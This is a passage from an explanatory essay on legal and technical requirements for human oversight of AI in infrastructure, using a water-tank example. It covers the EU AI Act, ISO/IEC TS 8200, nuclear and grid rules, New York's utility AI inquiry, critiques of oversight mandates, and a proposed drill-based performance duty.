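The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the supplier might build in an alarm for conflicting readings and tell the water company to dip the tank every day.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, here the water company. The company must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This oversight requirement comes close to the philosophical conditions of control, and it would rule out a night-shift trainee who is not allowed to touch the inlet. The company must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authorities.

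If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system. It can stop safely only if it has another way to run the tank. The Act has no rules on how to keep one ready, so a company that has not maintained its manual controls might have to choose between breaking the law and cutting off the water.

The company must also ensure that the data it feeds into the system is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the purpose. A false meter reading can still meet that requirement, and Article 26 does not specifically require an independent check of the meter.

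The 2026 amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff in using AI. Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They must still appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems described above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

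Older systems can stay exempt for much longer. A supplier that sells the first unit of a model in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Water companies that use those units are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may affect municipal water works. Industrial equipment often lasts decades, so some privately run plants could still have exempt systems in the 2040s.

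### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 adds

Article 14 requires that an operator be able to intervene, but it does not describe how to hand over control. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) describes the handover, and is a voluntary specification from two international standards bodies.

Designers following TS 8200 identify where someone can observe the system's state and where they can change it. The specification defines a "control point" as a place where a person can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. It defines a state more loosely than control engineers do, as a stage or phase of operation with some observable features. "Filling" could be a state of the tank even if nobody could work out the inflow, so a designer still needs the rank test to know whether the sensors are sufficient.

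In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. If the AI releases the tank's inlet ten minutes before the operator takes it over, and water is entering at 120 cubic metres an hour, 20 cubic metres flow in while nobody is in control. If the operator takes over before the AI releases control, the AI may reopen a valve the operator has just closed.

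During the transfer, the AI may not detect that the operator has taken over, and the operator may not know which of the AI's commands are still waiting. The specification counts every uncertain state as unsafe, so an operator at the tank would treat conflicting readings as a danger until somebody resolves them. This default is sensible when the operator can take an action that does little harm and can be reversed, but it does not help an operator decide whether to shut down something that people's lives depend on.

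The specification also accounts for the time, energy and materials that control requires, as well as its side effects. Closing the inlet has few drawbacks at first, but it can disrupt the pumps upstream and eventually leave customers without water. If designers estimate these requirements and side effects beforehand, operators will know which action to try first.

TS 8200 says the effectiveness of control can be tested, and has separate sections on checking a design, testing its functions and reviewing its performance afterwards. This is its most useful addition to the Act, because a company could use it to turn "able to intervene" into a test of whether operators did intervene.

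The specification aims only for a transfer of control within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity, so each company must set its own limits. It also allows the controller to be another machine, whereas Article 14 requires human overseers. Following the specification does not create the legal presumption of compliance that comes with officially recognised European standards.

### Sector rules that name the fault

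Some older rules are much more specific because regulators wrote them after accidents. The US regulation 10 CFR 50.34(f), a response to Three Mile Island, requires the nuclear plants it covers to have a direct indication in the control room of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. A light that shows only the command sent to the valve is not enough. The plants must also have an unambiguous indication that the core is not getting enough cooling. This can come, for example, from a meter that shows how close the water is to boiling, which Three Mile Island lacked.

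The engineering standard IEEE 603, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made binding, also requires that operators be able to start automatic protective actions by hand from the control room. The controls must take as few steps and depend on as little equipment as possible. A provider could satisfy Article 14 with a stop button on a touchscreen that depends on the same computer as the AI, but that would be much harder to justify under IEEE 603.

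The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the continent's main power grids. Under PER-005-2, grid companies must list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and verify that each operator can perform the ones assigned to them. Companies responsible for the grid's most critical limits must also use simulation to train operators for emergencies. Another NERC standard, TOP-010-1, requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

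Specific rules are easier to enforce than Article 14, since an inspector can check whether a valve has a position sensor. But they mostly guard against the kinds of failure that have already happened. A rule about valve positions would not have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield. General duties can cover new faults and new technology, but only if someone works out what they mean for a particular plant.

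### Official guidance and New York's inquiry

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published non-binding joint guidance on AI in industrial control. It has four principles: understand AI and its risks, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe responses to failure. The second is important because it calls for the plant's owner to consider whether to use AI there at all, before any question of how to supervise it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses that later question by setting out how providers must make high-risk systems supervisable.

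On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began examining how the state's utilities use AI. Walton (2026) calls this an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, though it is still at the inquiry stage. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until 16 November, to submit a complete inventory of their AI uses. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. Utilities will then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

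New York's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. It therefore includes the outage warnings and demand forecasts that the EU's draft examples leave out. The commission's concerns include false statements, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". An inventory could reveal that several utilities depend on the same product, so one fault could affect them all. But the commission would need test results to judge whether an operator can carry out a written procedure.

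### The case against oversight duties

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, because they rely too much on an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and often cannot judge its quality. Requiring oversight can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person supervising it. The supervisor also gets the blame when the system fails, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

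Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that the law should regulate a person and machine as one system instead of inserting a person. Lawmakers often add a person to compensate for a machine's weakness, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They also distinguish several reasons for including a person, such as correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, slowing a decision down or accepting responsibility. Someone well placed to do one of these may be useless for another.

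Much of Green's evidence comes from decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where it is hard to tell afterwards whether an override was right. An operator filling the tank can see within an hour whether the level has stopped rising, and a simulator can repeat the same fault for every crew. Infrastructure operators therefore have a better chance of learning to supervise well. But the takeover experiments and the failures at FirstEnergy and Buncefield support Green's main point that giving someone the job of oversight does not make them able to do it.

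Keeping a record of oversight does not solve this problem. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, distinguishes a record that somebody oversaw a decision from evidence of what that oversight involved. It asks whether an organisation could show, six months later, what a doctor saw before overriding an AI recommendation. A log entry such as "operator approved" would not show whether the operator had looked at anything except the AI's report.

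### A duty to demonstrate performance

The law could instead require companies to show that their operators can intervene successfully. This would partly answer Green's criticism, since he wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Nuclear regulators already ask for such evidence, as they did with the American plant that allowed 11.3 minutes to switch over its emergency cooling.

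For the tank, a regulator might write the duty as follows:

1. **Fault.** In an unannounced drill, the tank holds 700 cubic metres and 120 cubic metres an hour are flowing in. The outlet shuts, but its meter still shows 100.
2. **Time limit.** The crew stops the inflow within 120 minutes of the outlet shutting.
3. **Independent confirmation.** Somebody confirms that the inflow has stopped without relying on the control system or the AI, for example by reading a mechanical gauge on the inlet pipe.
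4. **Recorded drill.** The company records what the screens showed, when the crew noticed the fault, what they did and how they confirmed the result. Every operator takes part at least once a year, and the company reports failures to the regulator.
5. **Failure.** Until a crew passes, the company keeps the tank at or below 650 cubic metres during that crew's shifts.

After 120 minutes the tank would hold 940 cubic metres, which leaves half an hour before it overflows. If software takes 25 minutes to detect the mismatch, the crew takes 40 to diagnose it and choose a response, and the flow takes 5 to stop, a remote command ends the inflow after 70 minutes. If the drill also disables the remote command and a technician has to drive 75 minutes, the same crew would take 145 minutes and miss the limit. A crew that spent only 10 minutes choosing a response and sent the technician before finishing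 the diagnosis would take 115 minutes and meet it.

The lower starting level gives the slower crew the same margin. In 145 minutes, 290 cubic metres flow in, which raises the volume from 650 to 940 cubic metres. The company can therefore reduce the risk immediately while it trains the crew or improves the equipment.

Drills like this could still give false reassurance. Operators may learn to recognise the one fault the rule specifies, so the regulator should vary which instrument fails. It should also sometimes run a drill in which the AI is right and the crew should not intervene, because otherwise a crew could pass by closing the inlet at every odd reading. People also tend to be more alert when they suspect a drill. Small water companies may find annual drills expensive, although several could share a simulator.

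A performance duty can also show that a human is the wrong safeguard. If a regulator set a 22-second limit for switching reactors by hand, matching the time available in Spain, every crew would probably fail, and the company would have to install automatic protection or run the grid with a larger margin.
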